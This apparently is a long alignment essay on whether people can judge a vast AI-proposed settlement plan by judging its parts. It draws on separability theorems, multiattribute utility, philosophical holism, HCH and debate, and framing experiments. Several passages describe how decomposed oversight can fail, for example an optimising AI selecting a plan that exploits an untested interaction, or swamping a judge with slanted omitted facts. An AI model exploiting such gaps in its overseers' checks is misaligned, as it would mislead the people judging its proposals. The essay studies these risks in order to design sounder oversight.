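The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but the judge's own ratings out of ten may not be those scores. For example, ranking rectangular fields by area is separable, and adding the logarithms of length and width gives the right ranking, but adding length and width themselves does not. To find the right scale, the judge can use one part to measure another. They might take a fixed improvement to the clinics and ask how much extra water would be worth the same. If the answer is 20 litres per person per day, the next increase worth the same improvement might be 30 litres, and the one after that 50. These three increases are equal steps in value. The method works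 only if the trade-off between clinics and water doesn't depend on the schools, which separability ensures.

Three parts are required because separability is a weak condition when there are only two. It then means little more than that improving one part always improves the whole. The rule x + y + xy² satisfies this for positive x and y, but no rescaling turns it into a sum.

Yes-or-no features need something stronger too, because they can't change by tiny amounts. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) uses a condition called statewise cancellation, which applies to two equally long lists of options where each feature appears as often on one list as on the other. If values add up, the two lists have the same total, so a judge can't prefer every option on one list to its partner on the other. The clash rule allows such preferences when one list contains "tannery only" and "reservoir only"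 and the other contains "both" and "neither". Each feature appears once on each list, yet the judge prefers "tannery only" to "both" and "reservoir only" to "neither". Separability rules out the simplest failures of this kind, but a sum can exist only if the condition also holds for longer lists.

A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 greatly reduces the work of checking separability for every group of parts, which otherwise looks hopeless because 30 parts form over a billion groups. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates it and proves a version for gambles. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their overlap and what remains of each, separately and together, are separable too. For example, if water and clinics form a separable group, and so do clinics and schools, then each of the three is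 separable alone, as are water and schools together, and all three together. A judge could therefore establish separability for all the groups among 30 parts by checking 29 pairs, each overlapping the next, that link the parts in a chain.

However, *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which Gorman's result fails for groups that are separable only in a looser sense, where a change can matter in some settings and make no difference in others. A settlement plan has many such cases. For example, a better bus to the clinic is an improvement if the clinic exists but otherwise makes no difference.

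### One constant for every interaction

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options when several goals conflict, often use a rule a little more flexible than a sum. The rule allows parts to affect one another's value, but one number controls all these effects. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by Keeney and Raiffa, describes how to use the rule in practice.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the conditions for at least three parts. For some one part, the judge's trade-offs between it and each of the others must not depend on the rest, and neither must the judge's choices between gambles on that part alone. The judge's values, which Keeney calls utilities, then either add up or satisfy

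1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁·u₁) × (1 + k·k₂·u₂) × … × (1 + k·kₙ·uₙ).

Here *u* is the value of the whole option and *uᵢ* the score of part *i*, each on a scale from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The weight *kᵢ* is the value of an option with part *i* at its best and everything else at its worst. The interaction constant *k* is always greater than −1. With two parts, the formula becomes

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂.

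If the weights sum to 1, there is no interaction and the values add up. If they sum to more than 1, *k* is negative and the parts can substitute for one another. If they sum to less than 1, *k* is positive and the parts complement one another. The weights determine *k*, so the judge doesn't have to answer any extra questions to find it.

Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, worked through a case at Woodward-Clyde, a group of engineering consultancies. In 1972 its planning committee had assumed that overall value was a weighted sum, with weights adding up to 1. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firms, then assessed Nair's preferences over ten measures, such as retained earnings, pay and staff training. Nair compared a certainty of the best level of retained earnings, with everything else at its worst, with a gamble between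 everything at its best and everything at its worst. He was indifferent when the gamble had a 67 percent chance of the best outcome, so the weight on retained earnings was 0.67.

Comparisons with the other measures then gave weights that summed to 4.505, far above 1, which puts *k* just above −1. The weight on the retirement plan was about 0.44. Adding it to the weight on earnings would give 1.11, more than the value of having all ten measures at their best. The multiplicative rule gives about 0.82. The committee explained that a firm with high earnings can use them to fix its other problems. But fixing those problems takes time, and the longer they last, the less high earnings make up for them. Nair first gave a figure of 75 percent for a single year, then lowered it to 67 percent when he considered averages over three years.

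Even this rule can't represent the tannery and the reservoir. Every bracket in the product is positive, so improving one part always improves the whole, though the size of the gain can depend on the other parts.

### What interactions cost

A rule that can represent any pattern of values over yes-or-no features needs a separate number for every combination of them. Keeney describes an early study by Yntema and Klem that used a rule of this general kind. Twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. With three features, the rule needed eight constants as well as a scale for each feature. The researchers then showed each pilot 40 pairs of landings, compared the pilot's choices with the rule's predictions, and found the results satisfactory. This test was possible because a pilot can easily imagine a whole landing with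 three features.

The number of judgments grows very quickly with the number of features:

| Judgments on | 30 features | 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 30 | 100,000 |
| Every pair | 435 | 4,999,950,000 |
| Every group of three | 4,060 | about 167 trillion |
| Every combination | 1,073,741,823 | a number with 30,103 digits |

Judging the groups of three pages alone would take about 950 million years, at a minute each and eight hours a day. Decomposition takes far less work if features interact only in pairs. With 30 such features, 465 judgments would determine the value of more than a billion options. But somebody has to know that there are no larger interactions.

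Small interactions can together outweigh the value of the features themselves, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. Keeney suggests that a sum or a product may be a good approximation even when the conditions for it don't hold precisely, which is reasonable for a handful of features. But if 30 features are each worth 1 and every pair has an interaction of −0.1, the features contribute 30 and the pairs subtract 43.5, leaving −13.5. For the settlement plan, an average interaction of minus one fifty-thousandth of a page's value would cancel the value of all 100,000 pages. No judge looking at two pages could detect an effect that small. Interactions would partly cancel out if some were good and some were bad, but a plan whose pages all compete for the same water or land could have mostly negative interactions.

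Knowing which features can interact would help a great deal. Bacchus and Grove (2013) point out that independence greatly reduces the number of probabilities people must estimate, and argue that a similar approach is plausible for values because they are often highly structured too. If 30 features fell into six groups of five, with no interactions between groups, 186 judgments would cover every combination within every group.

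A judge who doesn't know the groups could try to discover them. *Learning and Testing Variable Partitions* (Bogdanov and Wang, 2020) gives a method for finding them in time that grows roughly with the square of the number of features. The grouping it finds may fit much worse than the best one, by a factor that grows with the number of groups and the square of the number of features. The method also requires the values of whole options, which the judge of the settlement plan can't provide.

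### Why the judge cannot simply check

The obvious way to test separability is to rank two possibilities for one part, change the other parts, and see whether the ranking changes. For one question in a 30-question referendum, a complete test would have to cover all 536,870,912 possible results on the other 29.

Random tests are far cheaper. Bogdanov and Prakriya, in *Direct Sum and Partitionability Testing over General Groups*, analyse one that needs only four judgments. For the settlement, it would go like this:

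1. Choose two complete plans at random.
2. Choose some of their parts at random, and swap those parts between the plans to make two hybrids.
3. Check whether the two hybrids have the same total value as the two original plans.

If an option's value is the sum of its parts' values, the totals always match, because the hybrids contain exactly the same parts as the originals. If the judge's values are far from any such sum, the test fails with probability at least proportional to that distance, regardless of the number of parts. *New Direct Sum Tests* (Westover, Yu and Zheng, 2024) proves a similar result for a test of the same form on functions with only two possible values.

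So the number of judgments needn't be a problem. But all four are judgments on whole plans, two of which are random hybrids, and a judge who could make them wouldn't need to break the plans into parts.

The guarantee also covers only most options. Suppose the features' values add up perfectly except when all 30 good features are present, in which case the result is a disaster. A random test would have at most about four chances in a billion of including that case. But a capable AI doesn't choose its plan at random. If it searches for the plan with the highest total, it will pick the disastrous one, because that plan has all 30 good features.

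Analysts check the conditions by asking people directly. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) argues that people can reasonably be expected to tell whether the conditions hold, because each one concerns only trade-offs between two attributes, or gambles on one. Keeney asked Nair to assume that everything except two measures was fixed at a convenient level, and to say how much of one he would exchange for the other. With ten measures, Nair could imagine the other eight at different levels and ask himself whether his answer would change.

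At first, Keeney and Nair wanted to measure pay separately for three groups: senior principals, junior principals and associates, and candidates to become associates. But how much of the firm's earnings Nair would give up to raise the candidates' pay depended on how much the other two groups were getting. If those groups got large raises, it seemed fair to spend more on the candidates. So Keeney and Nair went back to a single measure of pay and relied on the committee members to keep fairness in mind when they used it.

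This is a sensible repair, and a judge of the settlement plan could make similar ones. But it depended on Nair noticing the problem, which he could do because he knew all three groups. The claim that a trade-off between two pages never depends on the rest of the plan is a claim about the other 99,998 pages. The judge can try a few dozen versions of those pages and find the same ranking each time, but concluding that the ranking holds for all versions is extrapolation, so the finitude problem returns. The rule with an extra term for 21 features passes every separability test the judge can run on options with 20 or fewer. Gorman's theorem doesn't help, because it reduces the number of groups to check, but each check still covers every possible state of the other parts.

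Extrapolation from one region to another can fail even when values add up in both. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) describes two regions that each have their own sum, but no sum that works for both. Values in the first region rise without limit towards the border, yet every option across the border is better still, so no single scale can cover both regions. The paper also shows that sums for overlapping regions can be joined by rescaling them to agree on the overlap. A judge could extend a rule from villages to towns this way, but would need judgments about towns.

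An interaction could plausibly appear only at a large scale. A judge who considers up to 20 streets at a time might find that a security camera improves each of them, whatever the other 19 have. But if every street in the settlement has a camera, nobody can go anywhere unseen, and the judge may strongly object to that. One sentence is enough to describe this problem, so the judge can evaluate it without reading the whole plan. The dangerous interactions are those that nobody can describe briefly, or that nobody thinks to mention.

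Separability might rest on an argument of principle instead of testing. Philosophers have used one against average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, creating a person with a wellbeing of 5 is good if the average over everyone who has ever lived is 4, and bad if that average is 6. Whether creating the person is good could therefore depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, the simplest way to avoid all such objections is to accept full separability between people, which, given some other plausible assumptions, leads to a view on which values add up across people. The paper adds that some violations of separability are much less objectionable than others.

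A judge who accepts this argument could evaluate the settlement one resident at a time and add up the results. The clinic and the bus would then be judged together, because both affect the same resident's life. But the argument gives no reason to treat pages as separable, and someone would still have to work out how 100,000 pages would affect each resident. Many judges would also reject the argument even when the parts are residents. Nair cared how one group's pay compared with another's for reasons of fairness, not because he had miscalculated.

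### Why proofs are different

Long proofs don't have this problem. A step in a proof is valid if it is an assumption or follows from earlier steps by an accepted rule, and a proof is valid by definition if all its steps are, so nobody has to discover or test an assembly rule. Adding a step also can't make an earlier one invalid, whereas adding a tannery can turn a good reservoir into a bad one.

This is why a computer can check a proof that no person could hold in mind. Lean, a program for writing proofs, has a small core called the kernel that verifies each step. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) applies Lean to theorems about when values add up, including a version of Peter Wakker's additive theorem. The proof of that theorem builds scales out of equal steps, like the litres of water above, compares trade-offs across features, and then joins the results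 for different pairs into one rule for the whole. A reader who gets lost halfway can still rely on the result if the kernel accepts every step.

The kernel confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Separability is one of Wakker's assumptions, and the Lean version also assumes one statement about how different pairs fit together. Checking the proof further would not show whether a particular judge's preferences satisfy these assumptions. An AI could likewise attach a proof that, given certain facts about the soil, no waste from the tannery will reach the reservoir, and the judge could trust the reasoning without reading it. To prove that the settlement is good, the AI would first need a definition of "good" that the judge accepts for whole settlements.

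## The objection that value belongs to whole outcomes

Holists doubt that anyone could define "good" for whole settlements by combining judgments of their parts, but "holism" refers to several different views. G. E. Moore held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Jonathan Dancy holds that the same fact can count for an option in one setting and against it in another. A newer argument from AI alignment concerns judges rather than value. It holds that a person judges by responding to a thing as a whole, with no separate steps that could be given to helpers. A method of decomposition may work if one of these views is true and fail if another is.

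### Wholes that are not sums

Moore stated his view in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). His main example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. He thought a beautiful object has little value, and perhaps none, if nobody is aware of it. Awareness can't be worth much by itself either, since people are often aware of dull things. Yet awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of its parts' values. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives the example of a painting, which an ugly patch of colour can make more beautiful. A judge who rated the painting patch by patch and painted over the worst patches might ruin it.

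Moore distinguished this from cause and effect. A road to a viewpoint is only a means to seeing the view, and seeing it would be just as good if we got there another way. The view is part of the experience, so without it there would be no such experience to value.

Most of the conflicts in the settlement plan, such as the one between the tannery and the reservoir, are causal. Someone who thought value was the sum of the residents' happiness would still consider the tannery and the reservoir together, because bad water makes people unhappy. They would work out the joint effects of all the pages before adding up the value. Moore's claim is about how to value an outcome once we know all those effects. So page-by-page scoring can fail for the reasons in the separability theorems even if Moore was wrong.

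The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two ways to understand organic wholes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005). On the holistic version, which was Moore's own, each part keeps the value it has alone and the combination contributes a further value. If the parts are worth *a* and *b*, the whole is worth

a + b + c,

where *c* can be positive or negative. On the variability version, a part's own value changes when it joins the whole, so that *a* might become *a* + *c*. Both versions can always reach the same total.

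Moore's view of punishment suits the holistic version. Suppose a man's cruelty has a value of −10 and the pain of his punishment has a value of −4. If it is fitting for the two to occur in the same life, and this adds 6, the total is −8, which is bad but better than the −10 of unpunished cruelty. The pain stays bad, which explains why someone who approves of the sentence might still feel sorrow at inflicting it. If the pain became good, as on the variability version, simple joy would be the right response.

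Malicious pleasure seems to suit the variability version better. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) discusses an example in which John is pleased at Mary's pain. On the holistic version, John's pleasure is still good, but something else about the case is bad enough to outweigh it. It is more natural to think that nothing about this pleasure is good. Heathwood notes that Kant similarly thought happiness was good only in someone with a good will.

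The choice between these versions can't change the verdict, but it changes how we describe what goes wrong when helpers judge the parts separately. On the holistic version, each helper rates their own part correctly, but the total is wrong because nobody asked about the combination. On the variability version, the ratings themselves are wrong, because a helper who hears only that John is pleased will call that good. We could fix the problem by adding a question about the combination or by telling the helper what John is pleased about, but both fixes require somebody to realise that the two facts belong together.

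### Facts that change sides

In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy argued that even intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, can vary with context. In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), Campbell Brown compared this view with Moore's. Both views reject atomism, which holds that parts have the same value wherever they occur and that the value of a whole is the sum of its parts' values. Brown considers atomism absurd. Moore avoids it by denying that the value of a whole is always that sum, and Dancy by denying that the parts' values stay constant. Brown sides with Moore, partly because he thinks Dancy's approach introduces more values than necessary.

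Dancy's better-known claim, as he describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. Normally, if something looks red to a person, they have a reason to believe that it is red. But if they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. It then gives them no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, rather than a weak reason that stronger evidence outweighs. Reasons for action can change in the same way. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest, if the law interferes with people's private lives.

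Dancy claims only that any consideration could count differently in some other case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, this view allows that some considerations may in fact count the same way every time. That a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. But Dancy could be right even if suffering counts against every plan anyone ever proposes, and a judge who always counted it as bad would then make no mistakes. The judge can't be sure of this for the options that matter most here, because a far more capable AI may propose settings unlike any in which people have learned which way their reasons count.

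Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a common kind of argument that tests whether a factor matters by changing it and keeping everything else fixed. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates this kind of argument with a famous case by James Rachels, who wanted to show that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either. Kagan objects that this assumes each factor makes its own separate contribution, but a factor could make no difference in one setting and a large difference in another.

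Judges of small options could easily commit the same fallacy. Suppose a judge compares two versions of a village that differ only in whether people's debts are public. The judge finds them about equally good, because the villagers already know who owes money to whom. It doesn't follow that public debts would be harmless in a city of a million, where a stranger could look up anyone they wanted to threaten.

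Dancy thinks people can still learn from experience the range of differences that cruelty, for example, can make, much as English speakers learn the many uses of "and". They can then look at a simpler case to see how a fact *might* matter in a harder one. His view therefore allows decomposition by judgment. It is a much stronger objection to decomposition by a fixed rule, because a rule has to fix in advance what each fact contributes.

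### Rescuing the sum

We can sometimes make values add up again by dividing an option differently. Brown discusses a view, inspired by Kant, on which happiness is good for the virtuous but not for the vicious. With the numbers he uses for illustration, the four possibilities are:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

No single score for happiness works, because happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row. But the philosopher Graham Oddie noticed that we could instead score whether the person is virtuous and whether they get what they deserve. If being virtuous is worth 4 and getting what they deserve is worth 2, all four totals are correct.

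Redefining the parts doesn't always work. If virtue with happiness has some value and the other three combinations are equally worthless, no pair of independent yes-or-no features will give the right totals. Even when redefining the parts does work, judging the new ones may require more information. A helper can check whether someone is happy without knowing anything about their character, but has to know both to say whether the person has what they deserve.

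Brown shows that we can always find parts whose values add up to the value of the whole, if we allow stranger parts. For example, suppose there are three plans, A, B and C, worth 6, 4 and 2. The parts can be the facts that we don't choose A, that we don't choose B, and that we don't choose C, with scores of 0, 2 and 4. Choosing A means not choosing B and not choosing C, so its parts add up to 6. In the same way, the parts of B add up to 4 and the parts of C add up to 2. Brown concludes that, for facts of this kind, it isn't important whether value adds up, because a sum can match any values we give to the whole plans.

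This doesn't help the judge, however, because we found the scores 0, 2 and 4 by working backwards from the values of the plans, which are what the judge wants to know. Brown openly calls this reverse engineering. He also thinks additivity does matter for parts that can exist alone, like the quarters of a painting, since a painter might cut off the good quarter and keep it. A judge who is allowed to remove pages from the settlement plan is in the same position, and needs to know what each page is worth with and without the others.

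### Parts large enough to include their context

Zimmerman, building on earlier work by Fred Feldman and others, offers a more useful way to keep adding up the values of parts. He argues that the bare fact that John is pleased is neither good nor bad nor neutral, because it contains too little detail to have any value. He calls such a fact evaluatively inadequate. Most people would call it good, but John's pleasure could be innocent or malicious, and if he is enjoying Mary's pain, there seems to be nothing good about it. The fact that John is pleased at Mary's pain does have enough detail, and it is bad.

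Zimmerman also has to avoid counting the same value twice. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. This larger state is bad only because it includes his pleasure at her pain, so adding the two would double the badness. Zimmerman therefore counts only states with basic value, meaning those that have value but whose parts have none. The value of a whole is then the sum of the basic values it contains, and malicious pleasure is no longer an example of Moore's principle.

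If basic parts are small, the judge could rate them one at a time, and helpers could add up the ratings. The case of John and Mary is encouraging because one sentence can describe the relevant context. The pay rises at Nair's firm need more context because their fairness depended on what all three groups received.

The smallest part with a definite value could be a whole life. Heathwood mentions the view that a life whose days get better is better than one whose days get worse, even if the days have the same total value. Others think a varied life is better than one in which every day is the same. On either view, what a day contributes depends on the other days in the life. An 80-year life has 29,220 days. If each day took up one page and each page took five minutes to read, a judge working eight hours a day would need more than 300 days to read about just one of the settlement's million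 residents.

Feldman replies to these examples, as Heathwood explains, that perhaps we value variety and improvement only for their usual good effects, such as preventing boredom. If so, the descriptions of particular days will include the boredom, and the parts can stay small. The reply is plausible for most of the variety in ordinary lives.

But Zimmerman's theory doesn't require the parts to be small. It is compatible with a range of views, from one on which every state has value to one on which only the entire world does, so the judge can't use it to decide how much to read at once. Zimmerman suspects that the truth lies somewhere in between. At the end of the paper, he doubts that anyone will ever identify and measure the states with basic value at all precisely. Until they do, he says, judging wholes will remain a matter of "intuition rather than computation". He also admits that he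 isn't sure anything important depends on whether organic unities exist, since both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. But that agreement requires a verdict on the whole, which philosophers have for John and Mary but nobody has for the settlement.

### The best day, repeated forever

Variety is also the best-known example of a related problem in AI alignment. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a powerful mind that had almost all of human values but lacked boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky thought such a future would be almost worthless, even though every moment would be superb. He argued that human values contain several components like this, and that losing any of them could destroy nearly all of a future's value, not just that component's share.

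If values added up, losing novelty would remove only the value that novelty itself adds. The loss can ruin everything else only if novelty affects how much the other good things are worth. We could represent this crudely by counting only the distinct good days in a life. By that measure, 25,000 copies of an excellent day are worth one day, but a judge who rated each day separately and added up the scores would value them at 25,000 days.

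Feldman's reply doesn't help here, because nobody in Yudkowsky's example gets bored. A person who cares only about pleasure could insist that the repeated day is as good as a varied life. Many people would disagree, though it is hard to say how much weight to give anybody's reaction to a life so unlike any real one.

Yudkowsky's point is most damaging to schemes that score options against a list, like Keeney's ten measures for a company. The list may leave out something vital, and an AI that searches for the highest total will have no reason to preserve it. HCH is less exposed because the judge brings their unlisted values to every question. A judge who never thought to list novelty still wants it, and would object on hearing that every day in the plan was the same. The danger is that nobody mentions the fact that would make the judge object. A helper who reads about one day can't notice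 the repetition, but helpers who compare a few days will notice it quickly.

### Answers without steps

The argument from intuition is more radical, because it implies that judging may not be divisible even if value is. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, described it on a podcast as a key intuition against factored cognition. His example was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could solve very hard problems at once. When people asked how he had solved one, he said he realised that the answer should be a continued fraction, which is a fraction with further fractions nested inside it. He then asked himself which continued fraction it was, and got the answer. That doesn't sound like thinking that could be divided among a hundred assistants.

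Rafael Harth, who has written at length about factored cognition, thinks that nearly all thinking has hidden steps, so intuition isn't a special kind of thought. On his view, we talk about intuition when we can't explain a result afterwards. Someone asked what 5 × 8 is will think of 40 without knowing how their brain produced it, but we don't call this intuition, because they could explain the answer by adding up five eights. Similarly, a mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true and then find a short proof. They will then point to the proof rather than to intuition, even though the proof had nothing to do with why they first believed the conjecture.

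This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't help HCH much. Harth describes a person's mind as having a stock of steps that feel indivisible to them. A programmer may know that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else has to keep doubling to get there. Ramanujan's indivisible steps were enormous. HCH can divide a question only into steps that its judge can already take, and people usually acquire new ones through years of practice, not in 15 minutes. An expert judge would start with a better stock, but the tree still couldn't add much to it. For questions of value, we can't choose an expert, because the judge is the person whose values settle the matter.

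Ramanujan is a weaker example against debate. An AI could find the continued fraction by any method and then offer a proof, and the judge would only have to follow the proof. So answers that arrive without steps are not a problem for debate if somebody can supply the steps later.

There may be no such steps behind a verdict about value. Somebody who walks around a town and feels that it would be a good place to live can mention the trees, the noise and the way people greet each other. But this list doesn't prove that the town would be a good place to live, and they might feel nothing for another town that has everything on it. If the feeling *is* the verdict, and it comes only from taking in the place as a whole, then a judge who can't take in the whole settlement can't reach the verdict.

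In this strong form, the argument seems to prove too much. Nobody has taken in a whole country, yet people judge countries from the parts they have seen and from what others tell them. If those judgments are real verdicts, a person can respond to a whole through a limited account of it, and the same might be possible for the settlement. If they aren't, the judge presumably has no real verdict on the settlement either, and there is nothing for an assembled verdict to get wrong. The more moderate claim is that a limited account can prompt a different response from the one the whole would have prompted. This seems true, since a person can like the drawings of a square and dislike standing in it.

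Harth also points out that both HCH and debate contain a step that nobody divides. In HCH, this step is answering a question once the helpers have replied, and in debate it is judging the final statement. Where the step comes matters a great deal to holists. The judge at the root of HCH reads a summary of the whole settlement and decides whether it is good. The judge of a debate might decide only whether a pipe on one page is wide enough, and the structure of the claim tree then turns that decision into a verdict on the settlement.

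### Dividing the work instead of the value

Defenders of factored cognition can point to that undivided step and say that the method divides the work of judging without dividing the value. Nobody has to rate the tannery or add anything up. The helpers find out how many people would live near it, what those people would smell and where the waste would go. The judge at the root then considers these findings together and answers a question about the whole settlement. The public transit example from research on iterated amplification divides the work in the same way.

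This is a good reply to Moore. His principle concerns the relation between the values of parts and the value of a whole, so it is no threat to a method that never assigns values to parts. We can also say more exactly what the method needs. Let *s*(*x*) be the summary of option *x* that reaches the root, and let *v*(*x*) be the verdict that the judge's values support for the whole of *x*. The summary is good enough if, for all options *x* and *y*,

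s(x) = s(y) implies v(x) = v(y).

In other words, two options with the same summary never deserve different verdicts. *v* doesn't have to be a sum for this to hold. If the value of a life depended only on how many different good days it had, that number would be a perfect summary, and helpers could count the days.

The root judge sees only the summary. If a page carries about 3,000 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, then the ten-page summary carries 30,000 bits and the settlement plan carries 300 million. The average summary therefore fits 2²⁹⁹'⁹⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different plans, a number with about 90 million digits. Nearly all of these differ only in ways that the judge wouldn't care about, such as wording or the colour of a fence. The method fails if the actual plan is one of the exceptions, and nobody can rule that out without knowing which omissions would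 matter to the judge.

Deciding what a summary can leave out requires knowing what matters in the whole, which is much of what the judge was trying to find out. Dancy's holism makes this harder, because it holds that a fact's importance can depend on other facts, so we can't give every helper a fixed list of important facts to report. Whether a clinic's closing time matters depends on the buses, and whether public debts matter depends on how many strangers live nearby. A helper who can't see those other facts will sometimes leave out something vital, even when careful.

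Defenders can partly answer this, because the judge doesn't need to know in advance which facts matter. People often recognise that a fact is important when they hear it, even if they would never have thought to ask about it. So we could let an AI that has read the whole plan name a fact the summary omits, and ask the judge whether it changes the verdict. This would deal with a poisoned reservoir, because that one fact is enough to reverse the judge's opinion.

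The method works less well when the omitted facts matter only together. A judge could hear about a hundred small transfers of power to one office and object to none of them. If the AI instead says that, across 500 pages, the office gains control of the police, the courts and the water supply, the judge can check a few of those pages and will probably object. Scattered facts are therefore manageable if someone can briefly state what they add up to. A brief statement might not be enough in a case like the review of the film about Ruth, from Ought's experiment. We can say "the critic approves", but a judge who doubts it has to read the whole paragraph. If the evidence covers 3,000 pages instead, the judge has to trust someone else's reading.

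The number of possible challenges is also a problem. An AI could name thousands of omitted facts that each slightly lower the judge's opinion of the plan, and its opponent could name thousands that slightly raise it. The judge then has to decide which facts to consider together, which is close to reading the plan again.

### Which schemes each kind of holism defeats

The three views threaten different schemes, and some only increase the amount of work.

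| | Wholes are not sums (Moore) | Facts can change sides (Dancy) | Judging is a response to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fixed scores for pages | Defeats it | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| A fixed rule with terms for interactions | Makes it costly | Defeats it, unless the rule covers every setting | Defeats it |
| HCH | Makes it costly | Makes it costly | Defeats it if no summary prompts the right response |
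| Debate over a claim tree | Makes it costly | Makes it costly | Defeats it for most verdicts on wholes |
| Dividing only the factual questions | Leaves it alone | Makes it costly | Leaves it alone |
| Checking proofs and sums | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

Even if Moore is right, adding fixed scores could work if the judge scored basic parts instead of pages, and if those parts were small enough to understand. Some probably are, but a life or the fairness of a whole society may not be. Moore's view also allows, in principle, a rule with interaction terms, but with 100,000 pages such a rule would take far more work than anyone could do. Dancy's view is worse for rules, because a feature that nobody listed could change what all the listed ones contribute.

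HCH can handle both views as long as each question includes the relevant context. A helper asked "Is it good that John enjoys Mary's pain?" is less likely to make a mistake than one asked "Is this pleasure good?" But longer questions leave less of each helper's 15 minutes for the answer, and someone above the helper has to know which context to include. In debate, the defender can likewise argue for claims about combinations, and the opponent can object that a claim leaves out relevant context.

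Even dividing factual questions, which looks like the safest use of decomposition, can mislead a judge, except in proofs and sums. Dancy's example of the drug was about belief. Suppose one helper reports that the water tests are clean, and another reports that the laboratory always returns clean results. Both reports are accurate, but the second makes the first worthless. A tree that keeps them apart will mislead the judge about the water before any question of value arises.

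If judging is a response to the whole, that is a bigger problem for debate than for HCH. A debate can still settle whether the reservoir is safe. But if the question is whether a million people would live well in the settlement, the debate follows a single path through the claim tree, and the judge responds to one small piece and never to anything larger. We could add a final step in which the judge reads a summary and gives a verdict on the whole. The debate would then test the summary, and the scheme would depend, like HCH, on how well a person can judge a settlement from ten pages.

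## What happens when people judge options piece by piece

The judge can't take in the whole settlement plan, so nobody can compare a verdict assembled from its parts with the judge's verdict on the whole. But people can judge smaller options both ways. Psychologists have compared the results for gambles, jobs and colleges, and AI researchers have recently done the same for answers written by language models. Philosophers have also found series of judgments that each seem reasonable but together lead to a conclusion most people reject.

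### Two sensible choices, one bad pair

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to make two decisions. One was between

- A, a sure gain of $240, and
- B, a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000.

The other was between

- C, a sure loss of $750, and
- D, a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

In the first decision 84 percent chose A, and in the second 87 percent chose D. Most people (73 percent) chose A and D together, and only 3 percent chose B and C. But someone with A and D gets $240 for certain and has a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, so they end up either $240 ahead or $760 behind. Someone with B and C loses $750 for certain and has a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, so they end up either $250 ahead or $750 behind, with the same odds.

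| | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together offer the same chances, with $10 more in each case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two pairs in this combined form to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

B is the same gamble as D with $1,000 added to each outcome, so both pairs contain one copy of the gamble and differ only in the sure money added to it. In the first decision, most people gave up the gamble for $10 less than its average payoff. In the second, they kept it when they could have paid its average loss to get rid of it. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, and someone who applies the two tendencies separately ends up with less money.

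Holism about value doesn't explain this, since the dollars add up exactly. The instructions also told people to look at both decisions before choosing. In HCH, two helpers might get one decision each. If they reported their choices, the judge at the root would end up with A and D, but if they reported the possible payoffs, the judge could add them up and see the problem.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with several groups. The small stakes were in pounds and were one hundredth of the original amounts.

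| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Large stakes, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Large stakes, hypothetical, US survey | 88 | 66% |
| Small stakes, real money, pairs shown combined | 45 | 0% |
| Large stakes, hypothetical, US survey, pairs shown combined | 86 | 6% |

With small stakes, the effect was weaker than in 1981, but it persisted when people played for real money. Education made no significant difference in the survey. Showing people the combined pairs didn't always fix the problem either. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples, 29 percent still chose the worse pair, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

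They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose someone makes each decision separately, and the amount they would give up to avoid some gamble changes when we add a fixed sum to all its outcomes. Then there are two independent decisions in which they will choose a pair that is worse in the same way as A and D. Only people whose attitude to risk is the same at every level of gain and loss avoid this, and few economists think most of us are like that. So a judge could answer every question about the settlement honestly and still put together a plan that nobody with the same values would choose over an available alternative.

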